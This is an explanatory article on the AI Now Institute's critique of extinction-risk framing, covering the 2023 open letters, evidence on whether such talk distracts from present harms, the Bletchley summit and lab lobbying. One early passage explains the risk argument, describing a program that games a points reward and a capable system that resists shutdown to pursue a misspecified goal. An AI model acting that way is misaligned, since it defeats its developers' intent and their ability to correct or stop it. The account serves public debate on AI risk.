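# The AI Now Institute's critique of existential risk framing and the AI safety movement

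## The AI Now Institute and the two open letters of 2023

The AI Now Institute is a policy research group in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies behind it. Since 2023 its leaders have also become prominent critics of the warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and of the view that governments should treat this danger as the central question of AI policy. Two open letters brought the warning to a wide public in the spring of 2023.

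### The institute and its people

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University, which celebrated the launch on 15 November 2017. Both worked in the industry they meant to study. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker led a research group at Google. They planned to work on civil rights, biased data, labour and the safety of infrastructure. Crawford's examples at the time were decisions about insurance, airport checks and release from jail.

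In November 2021 the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, brought in Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West from the institute as senior advisers on AI. Kak and Myers West were in their last month at the agency when OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Now had become an independent organisation in mid-2022. Foundation grants fund it, and it states that it takes no money from corporate donors. The funding rule matters because the dispute is partly about who profits from which argument.

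Kak and Myers West have run the institute since then. In 2023 press reports collected by the institute, Kak appears as director and Myers West as managing director; by early 2024 they were co-executive directors. Kak is a lawyer who worked for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and advised India's telecommunications regulator. Myers West is a communication scholar who writes on the history of commercial surveillance.

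Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist, joined later and was in the post by November 2024. She came from a different field, safety-critical software, which runs in systems such as drones and nuclear power plants. In that field, an auditor checks a system against a published standard before anyone relies on it. According to the AI Now Institute, she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI, and then directed AI assurance at the security firm Trail of Bits.

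By 2023 Whittaker's main job was outside AI Now. Writing as meredith-signal (2022), she announced in *A Message from Signal's New President* that she would become president of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, on 12 September 2022. The AI Now Institute lists her as its chief advisor, but the profile is undated, so she may have taken the title after 2023. There is dated evidence of a link in 2023, when Kak and Myers West (2023), in *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, credited her with research and editorial contributions. In 2024 she wrote a paper on military AI with Khlaaf and Myers West, which AI Now published. Her statements to journalists as Signal's president are best read as her own opinions, which are usually close to the institute's, and as AI Now's position only where the institute has published the same thing.

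### AI policy as a question of corporate power

Kak and Myers West published their report, subtitled *Confronting Tech Power*, on 11 April 2023. Its premise, given in one of its headings, is that "There is no AI without Big Tech." They use "Big Tech" to mean mainly Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, and they trace these firms' hold on AI to data, computing power and geopolitics.

The data advantage comes from surveillance. A company that watches more of what people do online can build better consumer products, and it can buy other firms to extend its surveillance. Computing power is a barrier because large models are expensive to train and run, and few companies own the necessary infrastructure. Most AI start-ups rent it from a big tech company and hope that one will buy them; the AI Now Institute calls them "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech." Infrastructure owners can also use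 their position against rivals. Microsoft, for instance, threatened to cut off Bing search data to customers who were building competitors to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The geopolitical advantage comes from talk of a race between the United States and China, which makes a handful of companies look like national assets that the state should support and never restrain. Money is not listed as a separate advantage, but it pays for the servers, the acquisitions and the lobbying.

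Kak and Myers West conclude from this that the core problem with AI is the concentration of economic and political power. A biased hiring tool is a visible symptom, and fixing it leaves the company as powerful as before. So they turn to laws that others would not consider AI regulation. A privacy law that limits how much data a firm may collect reduces the firm's lead and makes some products impossible to build. Competition law can block a merger that would pool two firms' data. They also want to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company must show it is not doing harm, much as a drug maker must, and to ban some uses outright, such as software that claims to read workers' emotions.

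They are suspicious of any rule that the industry welcomes. Their example is a Washington state facial recognition law, passed with Microsoft's support, that required audits and consultation when many campaigners were asking for a ban on police use. In their view, companies had learned to back mild regulation to head off stronger rules, and they warn that audits of algorithms, then a popular proposal, could serve the same purpose. AI Now's staff also asked who gains from a proposal when they later wrote about extinction.

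The report mixes two separate ideas. The first is about power. Control of AI by a few firms would be at least as troubling if the technology were very capable as if it were poor. The second is doubt about the technology. Kak and Myers West suggest that "artificial intelligence" may be best understood as a marketing term, and they write that products in many fields do not work as their makers claim. A reader can accept the first idea and reject the second, and only the second could be weakened by technical progress. The report contains almost nothing about extinction, apart from a complaint near the end that the excitement of early 2023 was drawing energy towards "far-off hypotheticals."

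### Existential risk, and two kinds of work on AI's dangers

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual argument begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Developers could set such a system to improving AI, each version could do that job better than the last, and the result might soon far outstrip human ability. That would be welcome if the system did what people wanted, but developers already struggle to specify a goal exactly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a program that was meant to win a computer race but was rewarded with points, so it learned to collect them by going in circles and never finished. Such an error is a nuisance in a weak system. A far more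 capable system could reach almost any goal more easily if it kept running and controlled more resources, so a slightly wrong goal could give it a reason to resist shutdown and compete with people, even without malice or consciousness. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* compares the way people would lose to a chess game, in which a strong program beats a human player without depending on any particular move.

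Critics reject different steps of this argument. Some deny that AGI is near, and others deny that a system clever enough to be dangerous would be so hard to correct. The Brookings commentary is sceptical only about urgency. It treats misspecified goals as a real, unsolved problem, but recommends that policymakers put most of their effort elsewhere because general intelligence seemed remote. That judgement concerned the AI of mid-2025, which later systems have surpassed.

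The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, charities, funders and campaigners who work mainly to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Both organisations behind the 2023 letters belong to it. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, also campaigns on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and the Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that combines research with advocacy. AI Now works in a different field, AI accountability research, which studies the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and worsened working conditions, and who is responsible for them. Its typical evidence is a documented case. Kak and Myers West, for example, cite a 2019 paper in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on racial bias in an algorithm for managing patients' health care. Safety researchers cannot point to a past extinction, so they have to argue from trends, from small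 failures like the racing program and from general reasoning about goals. Much of the later dispute over evidence stems from this difference.

The two groups are less clearly divided than their dispute suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) lists discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power as harms that AI already causes, and includes support for the European Union's AI Act among the institute's efforts against them. Khlaaf is a safety specialist in the ordinary sense. She trained in the engineering of systems whose failures kill people, a discipline much older than the AI safety movement.

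### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first letter is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable, and governments should impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that any system built under them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Work on existing AI could continue. Nobody had an exact measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", so the staff later explained that a limit on the computation used in training could mark the boundary.

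Extinction was one of several worries in the Future of Life Institute's letter. Its list of questions begins with propaganda and job losses, then turns to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity and to the loss of control over civilisation. The letter adds that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders," a line that would fit in *Confronting Tech Power*. It calls for new regulators, liability for harm and public tracking of large stocks of computing power. It also calls for developers to establish that a powerful system is safe before they build it, which is close to Kak and Myers West's reversed burden of proof. But the letter asks for a robust auditing industry, while Kak and Myers West warned against treating audits as the main answer to harmful AI.

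More than a thousand people signed within days. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, Russell and the AI critic Gary Marcus, as well as three researchers from DeepMind, according to The Decoder. The text leaked before publication and pranksters added false names, which the organisers then had to remove. By September the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the total at more than 30,000.

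The second letter, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence in which the signatories call reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." They do not ask for a pause, a regulator or any other measure. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that the omission was deliberate. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, and thought that a list of thirty proposals would dilute the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The sentence also leaves out present harms, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the damage that people already feel.

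More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers initially signed the statement. Bengio signed again, now with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with him for work on neural networks and had left Google that month to speak more freely. The pause letter had drawn few signatures from the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, but the statement had their support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did executives from Microsoft, but Meta's leaders did not. Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation firm Stability AI, signed both letters.

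An obvious explanation is that the statement, unlike the pause letter, required no sacrifice from the labs. The Future of Life Institute offered a more charitable one, that the labs would have liked a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors carried on. The signatures alone don't show which is right. The lab chiefs also spoke about regulation that spring. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should step in, and he supported requiring licences for makers of the largest models. Readers of *Confronting Tech Power* would have found an industry leader's request for regulation familiar, and a reason to look at the details.

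AI Now's leaders and Whittaker have since made three claims against the framing that the letters popularised. The distraction claim is that focusing on existential risk draws attention and regulation away from the harm AI systems already do to people. The interest claim, made mainly in the debate around the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, is that talk of existential risk benefits the frontier labs, whether or not the people voicing it are sincere. The evidence claim, which AI Now's Khlaaf put to CNN and the *Guardian* during a new wave of warnings in September 2026, is that predictions of extinction lack the support that established safety engineering would require.

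## The 2023 letters and the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Myers West made the distraction claim while the pause letter was still in the news. She told a reporter that Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American AI market, that creative workers might lose their jobs in large numbers, and that companies were overhyping their products. The AI Now Institute reproduces her statement that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now."

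The word "enforcement" is central to her point. A month earlier the Federal Trade Commission, where she had recently been an adviser, had warned AI companies against making false claims about their products. Regulators could pursue such claims under existing laws, while the signatories of the pause letter wanted new regulators and a halt to models that did not yet exist. Her complaint is only partly fair to the letter's worries, since propaganda and job losses come first on its list. It applies better to the letter's remedies, and best to the extinction statement, which names no present harms.

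### Whittaker on Hinton, and the essay in The Atlantic

Whittaker took the claim further in early May, after Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google and began warning that AI might learn to destroy humanity. Google had fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper on how AI harms marginalised people. Whittaker says Google forced her out in 2019 after she organised staff against a Pentagon drone contract, but Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she complained that she had seen no support from Hinton when it would have mattered.

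Hinton had also told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker found this stunning. She said that current harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and that for them those harms are existential. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me." She added that women, particularly Black women and women of colour, had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI, and that people had found them easy to ignore until "the father" spoke.

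Safety researchers use "existential" for threats to humanity as a whole, while Whittaker uses it for threats to a particular person's life or livelihood. Defining the term would remove the ambiguity but not the disagreement over which harms are more serious. When people reserve the word for extinction, they rank a wrongful arrest or a lost home as less serious before anyone has examined it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes a fuller statement in which Hinton calls the replacement of humanity the more serious threat but adds that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently."

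Whittaker also told Fast Company that talk of conscious machines drew people away from "what's real on the ground," above all the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. Her list of present harms therefore includes corporate power as well as biased software, which matters when researchers measure whether extinction talk distracts from those harms.

Her best-known phrase dates from June, days after the extinction statement, when she told *The Atlantic* that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" had hijacked attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Critics still repeat the remark, as in the essay *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025). In another interview that month, excerpted by The Living Library, she said that "Ghost stories are contagious" because being afraid is exciting, which would help explain why talk of extinction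 spreads more easily than talk of a biased benefits system.

Kak and Myers West made the claim in the same magazine in November 2023. According to We Count's summary of *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, they wrote that discussions of AI are often far removed from how people use it. They pointed to economic and physical threats that AI already poses, which fall disproportionately on society's most vulnerable people.

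### The argument in steps

According to this argument, newspapers, legislatures and regulators have limited attention, and extinction talk takes up some of it, so lawmakers focus on systems that may come and neglect the ones in use. On this view, the topic also determines who counts as an expert and whose injuries count. A committee asking whether anyone could control a superhuman machine will call computer scientists and the heads of the labs, while one asking why software cut off someone's benefits will call welfare lawyers and perhaps the claimant.

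Attention is finite, but concern about one AI risk need not reduce concern about another, since the hours a minister spends on extinction might come out of the hours for transport policy. Häggström describes two possibilities for neighbouring fields that draw on a common pool of attention and money. If the pool is fixed, whatever one field gains the other loses. But interest in one field may also draw attention to the whole subject, in which case the pool grows and the other field gets some of the increase. Which of these happened with AI, whether lawmakers neglected present harms as a result, and who got to testify are empirical questions, while whose injuries ought to count is a moral one.

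Häggström, who sympathizes with the safety side, had expected each camp to accuse the other of drawing attention away from its concerns. Instead he found many critics of extinction talk asking safety researchers to step back, and hardly any requests in the other direction. That may show tolerance on the safety side, but it may equally show that people who already have public attention have little reason to complain.

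### The replies

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety answered that society can address several risks at once. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* similarly says that dealing with present and emerging dangers is "not a question of either/or." Society plainly can address both, but it may still address only one, so this reply does not fully answer the critics, who were complaining about how editors and ministers were using their time.

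Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both letters, went further in June 2023. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* stated a strong form of the objection, including the charge that existential risk pushes aside marginalised people who speak about ongoing injustice, and called it very important. He then asked whether anyone would ignore future sea level rise because climate change already causes droughts. He also asserted Häggström's growing pool as fact, writing that media attention to extinction was speeding up the political discussion of regulation and so helping efforts to address present harms more than any earlier attempt had. He cited recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, but in June the claim rested on speeches, which are easy for politicians to make.

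Bengio also argued that both kinds of danger need much the same oversight, audits and tests. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, based their whole reply on that idea. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) traced present and future harms to common causes. One is that developers cannot make systems reliably do what they intend. Their example is a health-care algorithm that was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in for need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Another is haste without accountability, as when the Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty.

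Kak and Myers West cite the same health-care algorithm in *Confronting Tech Power* but draw a different lesson from it. Brauner and Chan see it as a small example of a machine pursuing a slightly wrong goal, a fault that could one day be fatal, while AI Now attributes the problem to who owns the machines. Their remedies overlap more than their diagnoses. Brauner and Chan want public control over data and computing power, which AI Now could accept, but they also want a strong auditing regime, which Kak and Myers West distrust. Work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, as Brauner and Chan admit, so a government with money for only one programme would still have to choose.

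Häggström thinks the dispute over attention obscures a simpler one about whether the risk is real. If Whittaker is right that extinction risk is a ghost story, even modest attention to it is wasted, but if she is wrong, diverting some attention from present harms might be justified. This seems correct, and it explains why evidence about distraction has persuaded so few people on either side. The evidence is still useful, because someone who takes extinction seriously should want to know how much the warnings divert attention from present harms.

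### Attention and money after the letters

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side, examined whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Grunewald gathered five kinds of indirect evidence: policies, internet searches, Twitter followers, funding and a comparison with environmentalism. Häggström and later writers rely on the result.

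The main policy was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Extinction risk had been in the news for months by then, yet the order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference over the same period. The UK summit in November was a counterexample, since three of its four round tables on risk concerned subjects close to extinction. Grunewald counted this as weak evidence that extinction risk crowds out present harms, because an international meeting has good reason to choose dangers that cross borders.

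Grunewald used Google search data from the start of 2022 onward and a simple statistical model that tried to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. The estimate for the AI Now Institute was zero, and most of the other estimates were also too small to distinguish from zero. Searches for AI Now were 0.9 standard deviations higher after extinction became a public topic than in the months before.

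Follower counts and grants showed a similar pattern. Critics who worked on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the extinction coverage, and Whittaker's count jumped suddenly. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. On 1 November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The comparison with environmentalism was weaker evidence. Few people accuse climate campaigners of distracting from air pollution, but Grunewald pointed out that few environmentalists care only about present damage, so there is almost nobody to make the accusation.

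Häggström concludes that work on present harms had a substantial net gain in attention and resources during 2023, but concedes that other causes could explain it. This concession is important because ChatGPT had increased interest in everything about AI. The critics also claim that present harms would have received more attention without the extinction story, and a rise in attention cannot show whether that is true. Grant-makers take months to decide, so a grant in August may reflect a judgement made before the letters.

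Another problem with counting followers and searches is that these counts measure attention to the critics rather than to the harms they study. A reporter who wrote about extinction in June 2023 needed a sceptic to quote, and Whittaker was a good one. The coverage may well have made her better known, but readers heard her remark about ghosts when they might have heard about hiring software or police databases.

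### Experiments on readers

An experiment can do what Grunewald's data could not, because the researchers decide who reads about extinction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments online with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, another 3,000 people in May, half of them British, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a convenient question after seeing the results.

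The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened.

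The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim depends on whether the headlines also lowered ratings for present harms. The figure in brackets is the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance alone, adjusted for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

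| Rating of present harms after extinction headlines | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

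In the first study, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing present harms as well. This was the only clear effect, and it goes against the distraction claim. In the third study, respondents judged present harms more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read, which fits poorly with the idea that the public is preoccupied with AI catastrophe.

The drop of 0.42 in May deserves more attention than it has had. If Whittaker's complaint is right, we would expect such a drop, because bias and lost jobs would seem less important next to extinction. It only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The drop did not appear in June, when the sample was larger, which is a good reason to doubt it. But the June study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and people rated every statement in each category,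 whereas those in May had rated one. Hoes and Gilardi report mixed effects and no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious finding than their title suggests.

Some safety writers have dropped that caution. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

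Other experiments support the main result. Häggström describes one from 2023 by Daniel Friedrich, in which people who first read about AI safety concerns then showed more support for tackling problems such as bias. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for a different purpose: to learn how campaigners might mobilise the public. They found that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health, and argue that years of extinction warnings have produced no lasting mobilisation. If so, extinction warnings compete only weakly for the public's attention.

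### Legislatures and regulators

Myers West had spoken of regulation and enforcement, and ordinary people who read five headlines and fill in a form do neither. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject, and a regulator who hires a specialist in catastrophic risk has one fewer post for a consumer fraud investigator. Public concern could therefore hold steady while the official agenda shifted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

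*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of extinction talk, reports that by the autumn of 2023 people were discussing extinction in places including the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. It is harder to say whether the topic displaced other concerns there. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyber attacks and disinformation, although it did not rule out catastrophe. Either side could cite this warning, since it suggests that legislators felt drawn to the topic but could resist it.

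*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), is the most systematic attempt to assess the claim as it applies to politics. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral. They break the argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and lawmakers legislating for future AI. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

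Swoboda and colleagues make a good case on investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does, and more money need not mean less concern for present harms. Their example for lawmakers is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Newsom argued in part that smaller, specialised models might prove just as disruptive. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported but allow that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction may think useless.

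California's experience is strong evidence against the crude version of the claim, that talk of extinction makes politicians forget everything else. It is weaker evidence against the claim that such talk draws some attention away from present harms, because the legislature spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows what its members would otherwise have done with that time. Swoboda and colleagues also don't test the part of the argument that Whittaker felt most strongly about, which concerns whose injuries count.

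A fairer test would compare the number of hearings legislatures and regulators held, witnesses they called and cases they opened before and after the spring of 2023. It would also need a broader definition of present harm. Hoes and Gilardi found that the public worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs. That list omits the power of a few companies over the whole technology, which Kak, Myers West and Whittaker consider the main thing that talk of extinction hides.

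## The 2023 UK summit and the claim that extinction talk serves the leading companies

Kak chose to speak about corporate power when she addressed ministers and AI executives at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had called the summit to discuss "frontier" AI, and the companies developing it were among the guests. Critics asked what those companies stood to gain from a discussion of catastrophe.

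### Critics inside and outside Bletchley Park

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. AI Now signed, as did Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. The signatories called the summit a closed event, too concerned with the remote risks of systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules." They wrote that people were already losing their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, or being unfairly profiled for loans because of their postcode. They mostly argued that the focus on remote risks distracts from such harms, but in the phrase about shaping the rules they also claimed that it serves the companies.

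Kak attended both days as one of the few representatives of civil society. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) objected to an assumption she heard even at the summit, that larger models are always more capable and that their growth is inevitable. Whatever its view on extinction, a government that accepts this assumption strengthens the firms that control chips, cloud computing and data, such as Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. She wanted people who represent the public to lead the discussion because the companies had a direct conflict of interest.

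Sunak had just announced that companies would submit models for testing before release. Kak welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the voluntary agreement "fragile" until legislators wrote it into law. She doubted that a developer would change a product against its own commercial interest, and asked whether testers would have enough money, access and legal protection. She argued that no company should release a system widely before showing that it had dealt with the risks. She also asked "safety for whom?", since a laboratory test cannot show how a system affects people when an employer or a welfare office uses it on them.

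Kak's worry about voluntary testing has held up well. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) praises OpenAI and other companies for letting government institutes test their models, but points out that companies still have no obligation to act on the results. Transformer's concern is national security and dangerous capabilities, which shows that someone worried about extreme risks can want the same binding rules as Kak.

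The summit's second day covered more than the open letter had predicted. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records discussions of election disinformation, public services and medical diagnosis. It also describes the new AI Safety Institute as a place where academia and business would work "side-by-side." After the summit, the AI Now Institute published a statement in which a group of civil society participants asked instead for research free of industry influence, on terms set by regulators and researchers. They warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI's risks would concentrate power further.

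The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, was one of the signatories. It could sign without changing its priorities because the statement described enforcing existing laws as groundwork for dealing with later dangers.

### How a warning could pay

Critics say that even sincere warnings of extinction can help the labs' business. The warnings may make the labs' products seem powerful, attract investors, make the labs the natural advisers on regulation, and steer governments towards rules that large firms can easily comply with.

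The advertising argument is that extinction warnings help sell AI by making it seem impressive. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments offer slight support, since extinction headlines made readers think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but the researchers did not ask whether those readers would be more likely to buy it. Warnings can also hurt sales. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports a complaint that Amodei has turned the public against AI, while communities across the United States are opposing new data centres.

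A reputation for caution is a different kind of advertising, which helps one company against its competitors. The usual example is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021 largely because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its main safety policy and dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, which the AI Now Institute reproduces, Khlaaf called the earlier policy a "veneer of safety" that had helped Anthropic market itself. She said the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors.

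### "The AGI Mythology" and the investors

The institute set out the investment argument most fully in June 2025, in a chapter of *Artificial Power* called "The AGI Mythology". Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that companies raise money by promising that AGI is nearly here. This works even when current products disappoint, because investors are paying for a future system. The promise also makes progress seem inevitable, since if one company fails to build AGI, another presumably will. Because the accepted way to build AGI is to use more data and computing power, most of the money strengthens firms that already own both.

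The chapter then extends the argument to people who fear AGI. According to the AI Now Institute, existential risk arguments "often have the same effect" as the sales pitch, because they too portray flawed systems as all-powerful. They also encourage talk of an arms race with China, which Kak and Myers West had already criticised in 2023. Brennan and her co-authors call this a Streisand effect, because warnings against the technology draw more people to it. They add that the people who have voiced these fears most loudly have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

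The chapter gives good evidence that companies sell AGI to investors. It cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI, for their contract, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Its evidence that people worried about existential risk sped up the industry is much thinner. It cites an interview with Geoffrey Hinton and a sentence about AI's possible benefits and damage from OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement. Neither source identifies an investor who invested because of such fears. The arms race has also led to export controls, which the chapter mentions, and these have reduced Nvidia's sales in China.

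Some of the chapter's doubts about the technology are also out of date. It calls the models of early 2025 shallow and cites a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. By late 2026, Anthropic had told investors that its model Claude was writing over 90 percent of its own code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Software that can do this would interest investors even without a myth. This doesn't affect Kak's argument about concentrated power.

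Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 is the nearest thing to a direct test of the claim. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Investors still bought more than $81 billion of shares, the most ever raised in a company's first sale, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The warning did not frighten investors away, but the sale does not show that it attracted them. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks in a prospectus, and buyers also had revenue and products to consider.

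### Who advises the government

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for regulation in May 2023, Myers West told the *New York Times* that his position was "such an irony." In a remark that the AI Now Institute reproduces, she said the people expressing concern were rapidly releasing the system responsible for the harms. The hearing gave her some reason to worry about influence, because Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run a new AI regulator. Altman answered that he loved his current job.

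Fear of extinction is only one possible source of this influence. In *Make no mistake*, an essay published in *MIT Technology Review* a month after the Bletchley summit, Kak, Myers West and Whittaker (2023) trace it to ownership. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, backed him and offered to hire staff who wanted to leave, and he was soon back in charge. The three also interpret Microsoft's promise to invest £2.5 billion in British cloud infrastructure, which Sunak praised, as an attempt to weaken a British investigation into competition in the cloud market.

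Microsoft got the outcome it wanted in the first case and a prime minister's praise in the second, and it did not need predictions of extinction for either. This suggests that the largest firms would have been invited to Bletchley whatever the subject. Extinction talk probably matters more for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which had less money than Microsoft in 2023 but could claim special knowledge of dangerous models. Extinction talk may also affect the choice of topic, and therefore of experts.

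### What the labs lobbied for

In one version of the argument about regulation, the labs want voluntary promises because these require little of them; in the other, they want strict licences because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Tech Policy Press' *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* similarly argues that AI rules may drive small firms out unless governments also act against monopolies. If both lax and strict rules count as victories for the labs, no regulatory outcome could disprove the claim. A better test is what the labs did when legislators were considering a particular bill.

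OpenAI's conduct in Europe fits the first version. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony, that the company had lobbied officials to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk category in the European Union's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, and AI Now had called for the same thing in a policy brief that April.

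SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, provides a clearer test because it came from people who feared catastrophe. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer in court for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and the Future of Life Institute complains that the company withheld its support until legislators had removed key provisions. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If extinction talk reliably produced rules that suited the labs, they would have had no reason to oppose this bill.

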